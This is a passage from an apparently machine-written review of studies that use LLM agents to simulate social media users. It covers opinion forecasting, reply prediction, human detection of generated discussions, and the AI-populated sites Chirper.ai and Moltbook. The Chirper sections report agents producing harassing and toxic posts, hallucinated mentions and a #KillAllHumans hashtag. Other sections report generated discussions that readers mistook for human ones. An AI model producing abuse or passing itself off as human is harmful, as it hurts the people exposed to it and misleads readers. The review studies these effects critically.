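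| Gap in the overall distribution (earth mover's distance) | 0.293 | 0.311 (Friedkin–Johnsen) | 0.311 | 0.337 (Hegselmann–Krause) |

A homophily gap of 0.180 is still large. If the real correlation between connected users were 0.5, the simulated correlation would be about 0.32 or 0.68.

The result on the overall distribution is the weakest. The 95% confidence intervals are ±0.10 for COVID-19 and ±0.15 for the election, so they include the best classical model's result in both cases. With 15 runs, an interval of ±0.15 implies a standard deviation of about 0.3 between runs. This is as large as the average itself, so a single run would give a poor estimate of this measure.

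*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) cites another LLM-agent system, OpinioNet, which outperformed three of the same four equation-based models on real social media data.

### Numbers that do not fit together

The first and last rows of the results cannot both be right under the team's own definitions. The earth mover's distance is the smallest average movement that makes the agents' distribution of opinions match the users'. Moving every agent to its own user's opinion would produce a match, and the average movement would equal the mean absolute error, so the distance can't be larger than the error. But the twin's distance is 0.293 with an error of 0.150 for COVID-19, and 0.311 with an error of 0.121 for the election. The team may have calculated the two measures on different scales or for different sets of users, but the paper doesn't describe doing either.

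The baselines have a similar problem. With a threshold of zero, a Hegselmann–Krause agent averages its opinion only with identical ones, so the model forecasts that every user will keep their last observed opinion. On the election data, its error was 0.371. A Deffuant–Weisbuch model with a threshold of zero should make the same forecast and have the same error, but the paper gives 0.450. At least one of the two programs evidently did not follow its formula.

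If 0.371 is correct, the twin's error of 0.121 is surprisingly low. Suppose each user's mood varies randomly from day to day around a personal average. The difference between two days is at most the sum of their distances from that average, so a typical difference of 0.371 implies a typical distance of at least half that, or about 0.186. No forecast of such moods could have a smaller typical error without information from the days being forecast. The twin did better, so either moods changed in a way its agents could anticipate, the last calibration day was unusual for many users, or information from the validation period reached the agents.

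The twin's average opinion is also hard to explain. Berjawi and colleagues report that it followed both trends and short-term fluctuations, including irregular swings in the COVID-19 data that they link to policy changes and news, but the agents received no news. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) notes that opinions on social media are not a closed system, and a simulation cut off from outside events should miss their effects. Mistral's training text may describe the events of 2020, but the team's description of the prompt mentions no dates that an agent could use to work out which event came next.

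Two known flaws in the validation are probably too small to explain this. The team set the weights of ties by counting mentions over the whole period, including the validation days. They also chose each model's settings by its performance on the validation data, which makes all the errors look somewhat too low. But on the election data, the twin's error was at most 0.177 at any setting, well below every classical result. Another team would need to rerun the code to find the source of the advantage. Until then, the claim that the twin halves the error is weak evidence that LLM agents can forecast individuals.

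### Sentiment is not opinion

Berjawi and colleagues used sentiment as a stand-in for opinion, which works poorly when people are angry on behalf of something they support. For example, "I'm furious that people refuse a vaccine that saves lives" is a negative tweet by a supporter of vaccination. The election data add another problem because they cover two rival candidates. A Democrat who insults Trump and a Republican who insults Biden both score close to −1, so the measure treats them as having the same opinion.

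The variance of these scores therefore measures how much users differ in mood, not political polarisation. The homophily measure has the same problem, because two connected users with similar scores may agree or may be opponents having an argument. The team considers sentiment a reasonable substitute for users' positions on these topics, but acknowledges that sarcasm and anger are a problem and recommends checking the scores against positions labelled by people.

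The twin may still be useful for forecasting how positive or negative users' tweets will be. A platform could use this to prepare moderators for a week of hostile tweets, but the forecast wouldn't show whether anyone had changed their mind.

### Little more than one tie per user

The COVID-19 network has 880 ties in the calibration period for about 700 users, and the election network has 677 for about 500, or roughly 1.3 ties per user in each. Connecting 700 users into a single network takes at least 699 ties, so the COVID-19 network is not much denser than the minimum.

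The direction of the ties is also odd, because an agent receives the opinions of accounts that mention its user, not of accounts its user mentions or follows. If someone replies to Joe Biden every day, their agent would influence Biden's agent but not be influenced by it. A real user's feed contains posts from many accounts that never mention the user. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* notes that researchers find it hard to turn social media data into well-defined networks.

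The sparse network puts the classical models at a disadvantage because they forecast opinion changes only from contacts. In three of the four, an agent that nobody mentions never changes its opinion. The twin's agents also have information about their users' emotions, habits and past sentiment. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of using an LLM instead of an equation from the effect of having more information about each user.

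### Removing attributes, memory and contacts

Berjawi and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time to see how much worse the forecasts became. The table gives the mean absolute error.

| Version | COVID-19 | Election |
|---|---|---|
| Full twin | 0.150 | 0.121 |
| Without contacts' opinions and posts | 0.255 | 0.195 |
| Without memory | 0.265 | 0.216 |
| Without attributes | 0.380 | 0.299 |
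| Best classical model | 0.309 | 0.312 |

Agents with no contacts still did better than every classical model. They kept about 60% of the twin's advantage over the best classical model on the election data, and about a third on the COVID-19 data. Much of the forecast therefore does not depend on social influence, which the simulation was meant to reproduce.

Without attributes, the agents were worse than the best classical model on COVID-19 and only slightly better on the election, so the LLM's ability to read posts was evidently not enough. The team concludes that real user characteristics are the main source of accuracy. But they removed all the attributes together, including the user's past opinion and sentiment. The attributes in the prompt might have helped by giving the LLM a detailed picture of the user's character, or simply by showing it that the user's tweets are usually negative.

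A simple way to tell would be to use each user's average sentiment from the calibration period as the forecast and see how much the twin improves on it. In the SocialSim challenge, agents that just repeated their users' habits were among the best. The Friedkin–Johnsen model comes close to such a baseline when its agents ignore their contacts and keep their inner opinion. In that case, its error on the election data was above 0.45, but the paper doesn't specify whether the inner opinion was a long-run average or the mood of a single day.

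### An Italian election with 100 agents

Composta and colleagues copied less about each user but simulated more of the platform. Their agents run on Y Social, with political leanings, toxicity and activity levels drawn from Twitter data on Italy's general election of 25 September 2022. Pierri, Liu and Ceri (2023), in *ITA-ELECTION-2022*, describe how they collected the data. The Twitter part of their dataset contains about 19.1 million tweets by 618,089 users, according to *Finding Hidden Swing Voters in the 2022 Italian Elections Twitter Discourse* (2024).

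Each simulation had 100 agents and lasted 21 simulated days. Composta and colleagues tested two LLMs, two feeds (popular posts from followed accounts, or random posts) and two starting networks (no ties, or ties between all agents). They ran each of the eight combinations ten times.

The agents belong to four political groups: the Right, the Centre-Left, the centrist Third Pole and the Five Star Movement. The team assigned each real user to the group whose politicians they retweeted most. Every agent started with its group's official position on civil rights, immigration, nuclear energy and the "citizens' income", a benefit for people in poverty. The users' own tweets did not affect these starting opinions, so all agents in a group began with identical views on the four issues.

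The team also compressed differences in activity by using the logarithm of each user's number of posts. If the maximum is set at 999 posts, a user with 999 gets an activity level of 1 and a user with 9 gets a third of that, so a 111-fold difference in posts becomes a threefold difference in activity. As on the simulated Voat forum, the settings largely ruled out very heavy users.

### Which behaviours matched, and which variety was lost

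For each run, Composta and colleagues calculated what share of each group's replies went to its own members, then correlated the four simulated shares with the four real ones. With the smaller LLM, the median correlation was 0.85 for the feed of popular posts and 0.6 for the random feed. For replies between different groups, the medians were only 0.17 to 0.4.

A correlation of 0.85 is weaker evidence when it comes from only four pairs of numbers. If the numbers were normally distributed and the two in each pair were unrelated, a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, would still occur 15% of the time. About 91% of the correlations within groups and 66% of those between groups were not statistically significant. Running the simulation more times cannot solve this, because there would still be only four groups to compare.

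Group size may also explain some of the match. If 40% of agents belonged to the Right and 10% to the Five Star Movement, agents replying at random would send about 40% of the Right's replies to the Right and 10% of the Movement's to the Movement. The team copied the group sizes from real data, so some resemblance was likely whatever the LLM did. Correlation also doesn't measure how close the simulated shares are to the real ones. Simulated shares of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% would correlate perfectly with real shares of 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%.

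The agents' posts were more neutral than real users' posts and varied much less in tone, even though the LLMs had no safety filters and the prompts specified a toxicity level for each agent. Hostility within groups was spread evenly across all four groups in the real data, but in one example from the simulation it was concentrated in the Five Star Movement and the Centre-Left. Almost none of the correlations for toxicity were significant.

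Composta and colleagues acknowledge that changing the LLM, the feed or the starting network made no significant difference overall. Agents hardly ever unfollowed anyone, and the team suspects that 21 days was too short for the feed to have its full effect. They describe such simulations as far from suitable for predicting real interactions quantitatively.

### How the agents' opinions moved

At the end of each day, active agents reconsidered their opinions on the topics they had discussed and chose one of five labels, from "strongly opposed" to "strongly supportive". Over the 21 days, opinions generally drifted towards neutral, whereas Piao and colleagues' agents had formed opposed camps.

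Composta and colleagues compared these changes with those in a Friedkin–Johnsen model running on the same network. The average opinions often ended up similar, but they changed gradually in the Friedkin–Johnsen model and in abrupt steps among the LLM agents. On civil rights, the Third Pole's agents switched to full approval and the other groups stayed where they were, whereas in the Friedkin–Johnsen model the Right moved considerably towards neutral.

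The abrupt steps in the graphs, which the team attributes to LLMs' difficulty with fine-grained scores, come at least partly from how opinion is measured. The prompt allows only five answers, and the graphs show each group's median opinion. A median on a five-point scale jumps as soon as half the group has moved, even if the agents change their minds one by one.

The resemblance to the Friedkin–Johnsen model may be partly imposed by the prompts too. Each one reminds the agent of its party's principles, which could act like the fixed inner opinion in the equation. The resemblance may also depend on the LLM. In a Friedkin–Johnsen model, every new opinion is a weighted average of existing or inner opinions, so no opinion can leave the group's starting range. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* found that some families of LLMs stay within that range when they deliberate, but others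 leave it.

More importantly, the Friedkin–Johnsen model is a theory, not a record of what Italians thought, so comparing the agents' opinions with it doesn't show whether they changed as voters' opinions did. The study compares replies and toxicity with observed data, but not opinion changes.

### Forecasting who will change sides

In *Language-Grounded Co-evolution of Opinions and Ties* (2026), Gu, Luo and colleagues did compare opinion changes with observed data. They classed each user as for, against or neutral instead of using sentiment. They simulated about 1,000 very active users from each of three data sets: tweets on COVID-19 vaccination, tweets on the war in Ukraine, and Bluesky posts on the 2024 US election.

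The team gave the LLM each user's own posts instead of assigning agents an opinion score. In an earlier trial, Gemini had often written neutral or even supportive posts about vaccines when told to play a strong opponent. At each step, one agent reads a few posts and writes a new one. With a set probability, it also unfollows one account and follows another.

The simulations predicted positions with 80–90% accuracy across all users. This is mostly because few people change sides, so predicting no change is usually right. Gu and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy only among users who did change.

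| Accuracy among users who changed position | COVID-19 | Ukraine | US election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 33.2% | 33.2% | 33.2% |
| Equation-based model | 33.7% | 41.0% | 39.6% |
| Worst of five LLMs | 33.8% | 39.4% | 37.0% |
| Best of five LLMs | 40.5% | 45.7% | 44.8% |

The LLMs were only modestly better than chance, and in five of the 15 combinations of LLM and data set they did worse than the equation. No LLM was best on all three data sets, so a researcher could not have known in advance which to trust. These results are much less favourable to individual forecasts than those Berjawi and colleagues report.

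The stability of users' positions also casts doubt on Berjawi and colleagues' measure of opinion. If most users keep the same position, a forecast of no change should be accurate, but on the study's election data it missed by an average of 0.371 on a scale from −1 to +1. Although the data sets and periods differ, the most likely explanation is that the measure picked up moods, which changed from day to day, while opinions mostly stayed the same.

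Gu and colleagues had more success with the network, where the LLM simulations came closer than the equation to the real structure on most measures. For COVID-19, the best LLM had an error of 0.026 on modularity, a measure of how strongly a network divides into communities, compared with 0.064 for the equation. On the Bluesky data, though, the equation reproduced homophily and the average distance between users better. In a comparison of the COVID-19 networks, the simulated communities also drifted closer together, while the real ones stayed clearly separate.

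Part of this success comes from calibration. The team compared simulations with the real networks to find the best probability of changing a tie, which was 0.03 for Bluesky, 0.2 for COVID-19 and 0.5 for Ukraine. The highest value is about 17 times the lowest, and someone simulating a new platform would not know which value to use.

The team also showed the COVID-19 agents invented news reports. Good news about vaccines increased average support for them, but so did a report of 94 sudden deaths after vaccination. Gu and colleagues suggest that the pro-vaccine majority responded by defending vaccines more actively. People could react this way, but an LLM reluctant to criticise vaccines could produce the same result, and the experiment had no real event to compare it with.

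## Do single posts and replies match those of the person imitated?

The Twitter and Italian election studies compared users' moods, positions and reply patterns, and the Voat study compared topics and toxicity. None of them checked whether an agent wrote what its user would have written. Agents influence each other mainly through text, so an agent that writes the wrong reply passes its error on to every agent that reads it. Researchers can test the writing directly by giving a model a real post and comparing its reply with the real user's.

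### Splitting a user into tasks

*Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* (Münker, Schwager and Rettinger, 2026) describes a simulated platform as two functions. The behaviour function takes everything a user has sent and received so far and returns the user's next message. The platform function filters, ranks or alters messages before they reach a user. Researchers can estimate each function from observed data and measure its error separately. They can test a new feed by changing only the platform function.

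The team then split behaviour into three tasks:

- **Posting.** Given a topic and a politician's name and party, the model writes a post.
- **Deciding whether to reply.** Given a user's earlier replies and a new post, the model estimates how likely the user is to answer.
- **Replying.** Given examples of posts and the user's replies to them, the model writes a reply to a new post.

The data came from political discussion on X in the first half of 2023. The English set had 930,000 posts by members of the US Congress and 17.8 million replies by ordinary users, and the German set had 155,000 posts and 185,000 replies. The team removed reposts, very short texts and anything with a link, then kept only the most active users, because the others had written too little to learn from.

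For the two writing tasks, they used a small version of Llama 3.2 in two ways, prompting and fine-tuning. Prompting puts instructions and examples into the model's input without changing the model. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's internal parameters using many real posts or replies.

### Prompting against fine-tuning

The team's main measure of wording was BLEU, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts how many words and short phrases of the generated text also occur in the real one. It can be misleading. If a user wrote "this law will ruin small farms", the reply "this law will save small farms" shares five of its six words but says the opposite, while "farmers cannot survive this" agrees with it but shares only one word. The second measure, embedding distance, is the distance between the two texts after each is converted to a vector. It can detect a paraphrase, but texts on the same subject often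 have similar vectors even when they disagree. The length ratio is the length of the generated text divided by that of the real one.

In each cell, the first number is for prompting and the second for fine-tuning.

| Task | BLEU (higher is better) | Length ratio (1 is best) | Embedding distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English posts | 0.015 → 0.085 | 1.63 → 1.00 | 2.02 → 1.46 |
| German posts | 0.009 → 0.025 | 1.14 → 1.02 | 2.53 → 1.50 |
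| English replies | 0.019 → 0.239 | 1.32 → 0.92 | 2.01 → 1.43 |
| German replies | 0.005 → 0.021 | 1.96 → 0.79 | 3.86 → 2.89 |

Fine-tuning improved results on nearly every measure, most of all for English replies, but even these matched the real replies only loosely in tone. The correlation between the sentiment of generated and real English replies rose from 0.39 to 0.59, so the sentiment of the generated replies accounts for about a third of the variation in the sentiment of the real ones. For German replies, the correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.25.

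The team trained a separate classifier to decide whether to reply to a post. It correctly classified 97% of both the answered and the ignored posts in English, but only 78% of the answered and 63% of the ignored posts in German. These scores are probably too high, because the team reported the version that did best on the test data. They also counted every post without a reply as deliberately ignored, although the user may never have seen it.

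A bigger problem for a simulation is that the user had replied to half the test posts, whereas real users ignore almost everything they see. Suppose a user sees 1,000 posts and answers ten. With the same error rates, the English agent would answer about ten posts that the user answered and 28 that the user ignored, nearly four times as many replies as the user made. The German agent would answer about 374 posts. A researcher could make agents less likely to reply until the number of replies matched real data, but the reply rate would then be an imposed pattern.

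### Realism in one setting

Münker and colleagues conclude that researchers should run a simulation only in the setting where they fitted and tested its parts, and should report the errors of those parts alongside any result. Testing the method only in English, for example, would not have revealed how much worse its German replies were. The team also considers prompting alone often insufficient, although most LLM simulations rely on it. Two of the team, Münker and Rettinger, had built such a simulation themselves, called *twony*, in which prompted personas argue about politics under a chronological or an emotion-driven feed. They describe it as a demonstration tool, not a scientific model of human behaviour.

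The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language, because the raw English collection had nearly a hundred times as many replies as the German one and the sentiment tools were trained on English text. The advice holds whatever the cause, because a researcher who moves to a new setting usually changes several things at once.

Taken literally, the rule would also forbid the experiments that Münker and colleagues want simulations for. They hope to find out whether a different platform design would have better effects, and a feed that nobody has tried is a new setting. Their two functions partly address this problem. If the new feed only changes how often users see kinds of posts that were already common in the data, the behaviour function may still apply, but if it mostly shows posts of kinds that users rarely saw before, no one has tested how the agents respond to them.

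### Predicting one person's next comment

The benchmark did not compare the fine-tuned models with one that knew nothing about the user, so their replies could have been closer to the real ones because they resembled that person's or because they resembled replies on X in general. Much the same team separated these two explanations in *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026), using a task they call conditioned comment prediction. The model receives a post and up to 29 of a user's earlier comments, with the posts they answered, and writes the user's next comment. It is scored on how close its comment is to the real one.

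The team used English and German data from X and comments on the website of RTL, Luxembourg's main news broadcaster. For each language, they fine-tuned models on 3,800 users and tested them on 650 others. They gave the model either the user's history, a biography, both or neither. A much larger LLM had written the biography from the same history, covering the user's background, language, beliefs and way of arguing. These are the results for Llama 3.1 in English, with embedding distance on a scale from 0 to 2:

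| Information about the user | Distance, prompted | Distance, fine-tuned | Length ratio, prompted | Length ratio, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.615 | 0.418 | 4.42 | 1.00 |
| Biography | 0.513 | 0.407 | 4.91 | 0.94 |
| History | 0.428 | 0.399 | 1.12 | 1.09 |
| Biography and history | 0.420 | 0.397 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

Once the model had the history, the biography added almost nothing, particularly after fine-tuning (0.399 against 0.397). This is partly because the biography only summarised that history. A description with information from elsewhere, such as the user's job, might add more.

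When the prompted model was given only a biography, without examples, it imitated the user poorly and wrote comments that were almost five times too long. Most of the simulations described so far define their agents by this kind of description. Some avoid the worst of the problem in other ways, such as Y Social's 200-character limit, but limiting length doesn't make the content any more like the user's.

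Information about the individual user made little difference after fine-tuning. The distance fell by 0.218 from the worst setting to the best, and fine-tuning without any information about the user accounted for 0.197 of that, or 90%. Adding that information reduced the distance by only another 0.021, so the model had mostly learned how people on X comment in general. The user's history helped the prompted model much more, but some of that gain must also have come from seeing what a short comment looks like. Giving the model a stranger's history would show how much, but Schwager and colleagues did not report that test.

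Comments are hard for any model to predict, because users respond to news and conversations missing from its input and might well write something else if they answered the same post again. In surveys, researchers can allow for this inconsistency by asking people the same questions twice. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) cites a study in which agents based on interviews with 1,052 people matched those people's answers about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Neither benchmark of replies measures people's consistency in this way, so a low score doesn't show how much of the error comes from the model.

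### Where style and meaning come apart

Fine-tuning made the English comments closer to the real ones in both wording and meaning. In German it brought the wording closer but barely changed the similarity in meaning. In Luxembourgish it moved the comments further from the real ones in meaning. Llama's Luxembourgish comments went from 29% too long to 10% too short, and their BLEU score rose from 0.007 to 0.009, but their embedding distance also rose, from 0.579 to 0.605. The other two LLMs showed the same pattern, as did a separate measure designed for Luxembourgish. The models had learned the form of a comment on RTL's website but not what its readers would say. All three models were small, and larger ones with a better command of Luxembourgish might do better.

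Individual examples show the same split in English. When someone complained about a meeting that could have been an email, the real user answered "Story of my life." The prompted model wrote "That is annoying." The fine-tuned model wrote "You should be grateful you have a job", which sounds more like a post on X but takes the opposite attitude to the real user's.

The measure can score a nonsensical reply as closer to the real one than a reply with the right tone. One user answered a report that July had been the hottest month on record with "LOL". The prompted model's reply, "By a landslide in the land of make believe", is just as dismissive. The fine-tuned model's reply, "LOL the Moon???", makes no sense, but its distance from the real reply was half as large (0.13 against 0.26), presumably because it also contained "LOL".

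Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated language remains systematically distinguishable from human communication*, trained a classifier to tell replies generated by nine LLMs from real ones on X, Bluesky and Reddit. The classifier was right at least 87% of the time when the LLMs worked from a description of the user. Giving the LLMs examples of the user's writing made their replies harder to detect, but the description made hardly any difference.

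The team then had each LLM write 20 replies to a post and picked the one that looked most human and the one closest in meaning to the real reply. These were the same reply only 5–10% of the time, compared with 5% by chance, so how human a reply looked was almost unrelated to how closely it matched the real reply's meaning.

### Discussions that convince readers

People are much worse than classifiers at telling generated text from real text. In *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025), 203 participants saw pairs of discussions under the same Reddit post, one real and one generated, and tried to pick the real one. They were wrong in 39% of 1,205 judgements. They identified the real discussion 66% of the time when GPT-4o had written the other and 56% when Llama 3 had.

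Guessing would give 50%. If participants guessed whenever they didn't recognise the real discussion, they recognised it in about 22% of cases, since 22% plus half of the remaining 78% makes 61%. For Llama 3, they recognised it in only 12% of cases. According to the supplement to the published version, *A Collective Turing Test of LLMs* (2026), participants familiar with Reddit did about ten percentage points better than the rest.

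The generated discussions convinced readers even though the LLM was not imitating particular users. It was given the same instructions for every comment, with no user profile or history. The prompt told it to behave like a typical Reddit user, include some typos and avoid explicit agreement. Bouleimen and colleagues also copied the structure of the real discussion, including who replied to whom and roughly how many words each comment had, so the LLM supplied only the wording.

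A reader who doesn't know the users can judge only whether a comment sounds like Reddit, so a discussion would look just as real if a hunter and a vegan had swapped opinions. Readers also see one discussion at a time, so they can't notice that agents in a thousand other discussions make the same joke or back down at the same point. The test therefore measures only whether the text is believable, which is enough for an experiment like Donkers and Ziegler's but not for a digital twin.

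Even so, about a fifth of the 58 participants who judged correctly at least 80% of the time mentioned that the artificial users lacked personality or agreed with each other too much despite the instruction not to, which matters for simulations of conflict.

### Does a twin need accurate individuals?

Researchers who study how information spreads or opinions divide are interested in populations, and many would say it doesn't matter which user wrote which reply. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) takes roughly this position, arguing that agents that vary too little can still be useful for studying large-scale patterns if their average behaviour is right, but not if the average is wrong too. There is some evidence that LLMs can get averages right. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), LLMs given only short descriptions of people reproduced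 several regularities in how groups changed their beliefs. A population-level model also avoids copying real people without their consent.

Münker and colleagues argue that researchers can apply a simulation's findings to the real world only after showing that the simulation is realistic, and that the key to showing this is to replicate individual users. Agents with invented personas can't be tested this way because they have no real counterpart to be compared with.

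Which side is right depends largely on whether the agents' errors are independent. Suppose researchers score the hostility of each user's reply from 0 to 1, and each agent typically misses its user by 0.2. Part of this error may be common to all agents, for example because the LLM is too polite, and the rest differs from agent to agent. If the shared part is *b* and the typical size of the rest is *s*, the typical error in the average of *N* agents is

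√(*b*² + *s*²/*N*)

| Agents' errors | 1 agent | 100 agents | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All individual (*b* = 0, *s* = 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Partly shared (*b* = 0.1, *s* = 0.17) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| All shared (*b* = 0.2, *s* = 0) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Individual agents are equally inaccurate in all three cases. In the first, their errors cancel out, so the population is almost exactly right. In the other two, adding agents soon stops making the population more accurate.

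The evidence suggests that LLM agents make many of the same errors. Pagan and colleagues compared pairs of replies to the same Reddit post. Replies by two real people had a median similarity of about 0.19, compared with about 0.36 for replies by agents imitating two different people. Similar replies could still be right on average, but the team also found that LLMs trained as assistants consistently wrote too little toxic text. Fine-tuning nearly removed the excess similarity on Reddit but did not bring the agents' replies closer to what the users they imitated had written.

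In *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the pattern shown in the table's lower rows. They tested LLMs on three surveys and on public reactions to the collapse of a Chinese coffee chain's share price. Simulating more people reduced random variation but not systematic bias, and the results levelled off at around 50–100 people.

They also found that predicting individuals better sometimes made the simulated population less accurate. This can happen because the best guesses for each user can add up to the wrong total. If 70 of 100 users like a post, a model that predicts a like from everyone is right about 70 users but overestimates the total by 30. A model that assigns 70 likes at random gets the total right but is right about only 58 users on average (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58).

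Someone who only needs substitute data could measure the shared error and subtract it. This works less well when the simulation is used as a laboratory, because the error may change with the feed. Say real users' replies average 0.3 for hostility under a calm feed and 0.6 under a provocative one, while the agents' average 0.1 and 0.2. Adding 0.2 to the agents' scores corrects the calm average but gives only 0.4 for the provocative one, so the simulated effect is a third of the real one. Interaction could make this worse, since each agent's mild reply becomes part of what the next agent reads. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* describes how such errors can grow or shrink as they pass through a network.

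A simulated population can also match human behaviour overall when its individual agents do not. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) used LLM agents to repeat an experiment in which hundreds of people played a game with their neighbours in a network, choosing each round whether to cooperate or exploit them. Cooperation among the agents fell early and then stabilised, as it had among people. But individual agents differed from one another much less than people did in how often they cooperated (a standard deviation of 0.069 against 0.170 on one network), and they responded differently to their neighbours' choices. The team had also tested nine LLMs and picked the one that came closest to the human average, so some of the agreement was due to selection.

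Agents like these might be good enough to forecast the same game next week. Using them to forecast a game with new rules would be risky, because the result depends on how players adjust. The same applies to feeds. To test a new feed, a twin needs agents that respond to each kind of post roughly as real users of the same kind would, and that differ from each other about as much as real users do. It probably doesn't need to predict each user's next reply, which may be impossible.

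## Chirper.ai and Moltbook: platforms populated by AI agents

On two public websites, Chirper.ai and Moltbook, researchers can observe what LLM agents do when nobody fits them to human data. Chirper.ai resembles X and Moltbook resembles Reddit, but AI agents are supposed to write everything on both sites. Neither site was set up as an experiment, and people create the agents for their own reasons, so researchers can only observe them.

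### Chirper.ai compared with Mastodon

To create an agent on Chirper.ai, a person writes a short description of it, which an LLM expands into a backstory. The agent then chooses its own actions from a list that includes posting, replying, liking and following. It also has a memory of its past actions.

The site used ChatGPT in 2023, according to *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023), but mainly Claude 3.7 during the period covered by *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026). A change in the agents' behaviour over the years may therefore just result from the change of LLM.

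*Characterizing LLM-driven Social Network* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared 1.5 million posts and 6.3 million comments by 65,856 Chirper agents with 16.1 million posts from 2024 on the largest server of Mastodon, a microblogging network used mostly by people. The paper's abstract gives over 117,000 Mastodon users, but its data section gives 177,355. About 26% of the Mastodon posts came from accounts labelled as bots, which the team separated from human users in some comparisons.

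| Measure | Chirper.ai | Mastodon |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of texts with up to 80 tokens (words or parts of words) | 42 | 30 (human users) |
| Texts with emoji | 23.2% | 3.3% |
| Texts that mention another account | 31.3% | 3.3% |
| Accounts in the largest group whose members can all reach each other through follower ties | 76.4% | 26.2% |
| Average clustering | 0.095 | 0.149 |

The paper doesn't report how often each account posts. Dividing the totals gives about 118 texts per Chirper agent and 70 per human Mastodon user, but these figures can't be compared as posting rates because the paper gives no period for the Chirper data. The paper shows hashtag use only in a graph.

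The gap in mentions is probably exaggerated. About 81% of the Chirper texts are comments, and commenters often mention whoever they are answering. The Mastodon texts came from the server's public timeline, which normally leaves out replies.

Zhu and colleagues also report that 99.83% of the agents' mentions were "false and hallucinated", but this percentage covers only the roughly 233,000 mentions of accounts missing from their data set. At least 2.4 million Chirper texts contain a mention, so most mentions probably pointed to real accounts. Some of those counted as false were real names that ran into the next word, because Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words.

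### Abuse and followers on Chirper.ai

Two automatic classifiers rated 1.5% of the Chirper texts as harassing and 1.3% as toxic. For Mastodon's bots, the share of harassing texts was 0.4%.

An agent's description strongly affected how abusive it was, but 31% of the 55,928 agents with harmless descriptions still wrote something abusive, and they produced 44% of all harassing texts. The remaining agents, about 15% of the total, wrote on average roughly seven times as many harassing texts as those with harmless descriptions.

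On average, 16.7% of the comments under an abusive post were also abusive, compared with 2% under other posts. Interaction between agents could explain this difference, but owners can also tell their agents to comment on a particular post, and Zhu and colleagues could not see when owners had done so.

Chirper's follower network depends less on hubs than Mastodon's. When the team removed the 5% most central accounts, clustering fell to 0.001 on Mastodon but only to 0.060 on Chirper. The simulated Voat forum had a similar fault, with many moderately active agents instead of a few hubs. Chirper's higher connectivity in the table is weaker evidence, because the team found many of its agents by following links between accounts, which tends to miss isolated ones.

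### A year of homophily and influence

Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, analysed 7 million English posts by 32,000 Chirper agents between April 2023 and May 2024. They found homophily, with an agent's posts on average 1.91 times as similar to those of accounts it followed as to those of other accounts. They made this comparison month by month to show that agents were already alike when they connected. However, they describe each agent by the average of its posts, and if that average includes posts written after the agents connected, some of the similarity could have developed later.

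Hashemi and Macy also report signs of social influence. The similarity between connected agents rose about sixfold in a year, including among agents without a backstory, while agents' posts drifted away from their backstories. But the test followed only connected pairs, which would also have become more alike if all agents had drifted towards the same topics or if the site had switched to another LLM. Hashemi and Macy acknowledge that their study is descriptive and cannot establish causes.

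In the study, 31% of agents had posted something toxic at least once, but agents wrote about 219 posts each. At that volume, a 0.17% chance of toxicity per post would produce the same share. Toxic agents also clustered together less than toxic people do. The correlation in toxicity across follower ties was 0.064, compared with 0.125 and 0.150 in two human networks. Only 91 agents used the hostile hashtag #KillAllHumans, whereas 1,833 used #AIRights.

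### Are Chirper's agents polarised?

Hashemi and Macy had GPT-4o mini label political posts as liberal, conservative or moderate, and found 7,185 agents that leaned liberal and 943 that leaned conservative. They then examined follower ties among 1,988 agents with a clear leaning.

| Measure | Chirper.ai | Human networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ties between camps, relative to random following | 0.34 | 0.53 |
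| Ties within camps, relative to random following | 1.23 | 1.40 |
| Assortativity (homophily measured as a correlation across ties) | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| Polarisation score | 0.78 | 0.33–0.42 |

The Chirper study concludes that the agents clustered less by political group than people do but were more polarised. The first conclusion is sound, but the within-camp ratio is not good evidence for it. This ratio divides the actual share of ties within a camp by the share expected from random following. Because liberal agents made up 84% of the network, random following would already put about 74% of ties within a camp. The ratio therefore could not exceed about 1.36, even if the two camps had no contact at all, so Chirper could not have reached the human value of 1.40.

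Assortativity is better evidence because it accounts for how many ties each camp has. An assortativity of 0.13 is consistent with so few ties between camps only if conservative agents, who made up 16% of the network, had about 5% or 6% of its ties. The camps were therefore rarely connected mainly because conservative agents had few ties of any kind. Agents avoiding the other side contributed much less.

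The claim of stronger polarisation is less well supported. The team left out agents without a clear leaning, which may have raised the score. The human scores used for comparison come from other studies, which had their own ways of selecting users.

Chirper's agents therefore don't show the strong partisan clustering that Larooij and Törnberg found among their agents. About 92% of those agents' ties were within their own party, and the parties were roughly comparable in size. One likely reason for the difference is that Larooij and Törnberg's agents all had a party in their profiles and read political news, whereas most Chirper agents had other interests.

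### Moltbook and its heaviest users

Moltbook opened in late January 2026. Its agents run on OpenClaw, a program that activates each one every few hours to read the site and possibly post. Their owners write the instructions that define their characters. Meta bought the site in March, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) uses the largest data set, with 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by about 185,000 agents up to 6 October. Activity peaked early, at nearly 124,000 active agents a week, and then fell by more than 90%.

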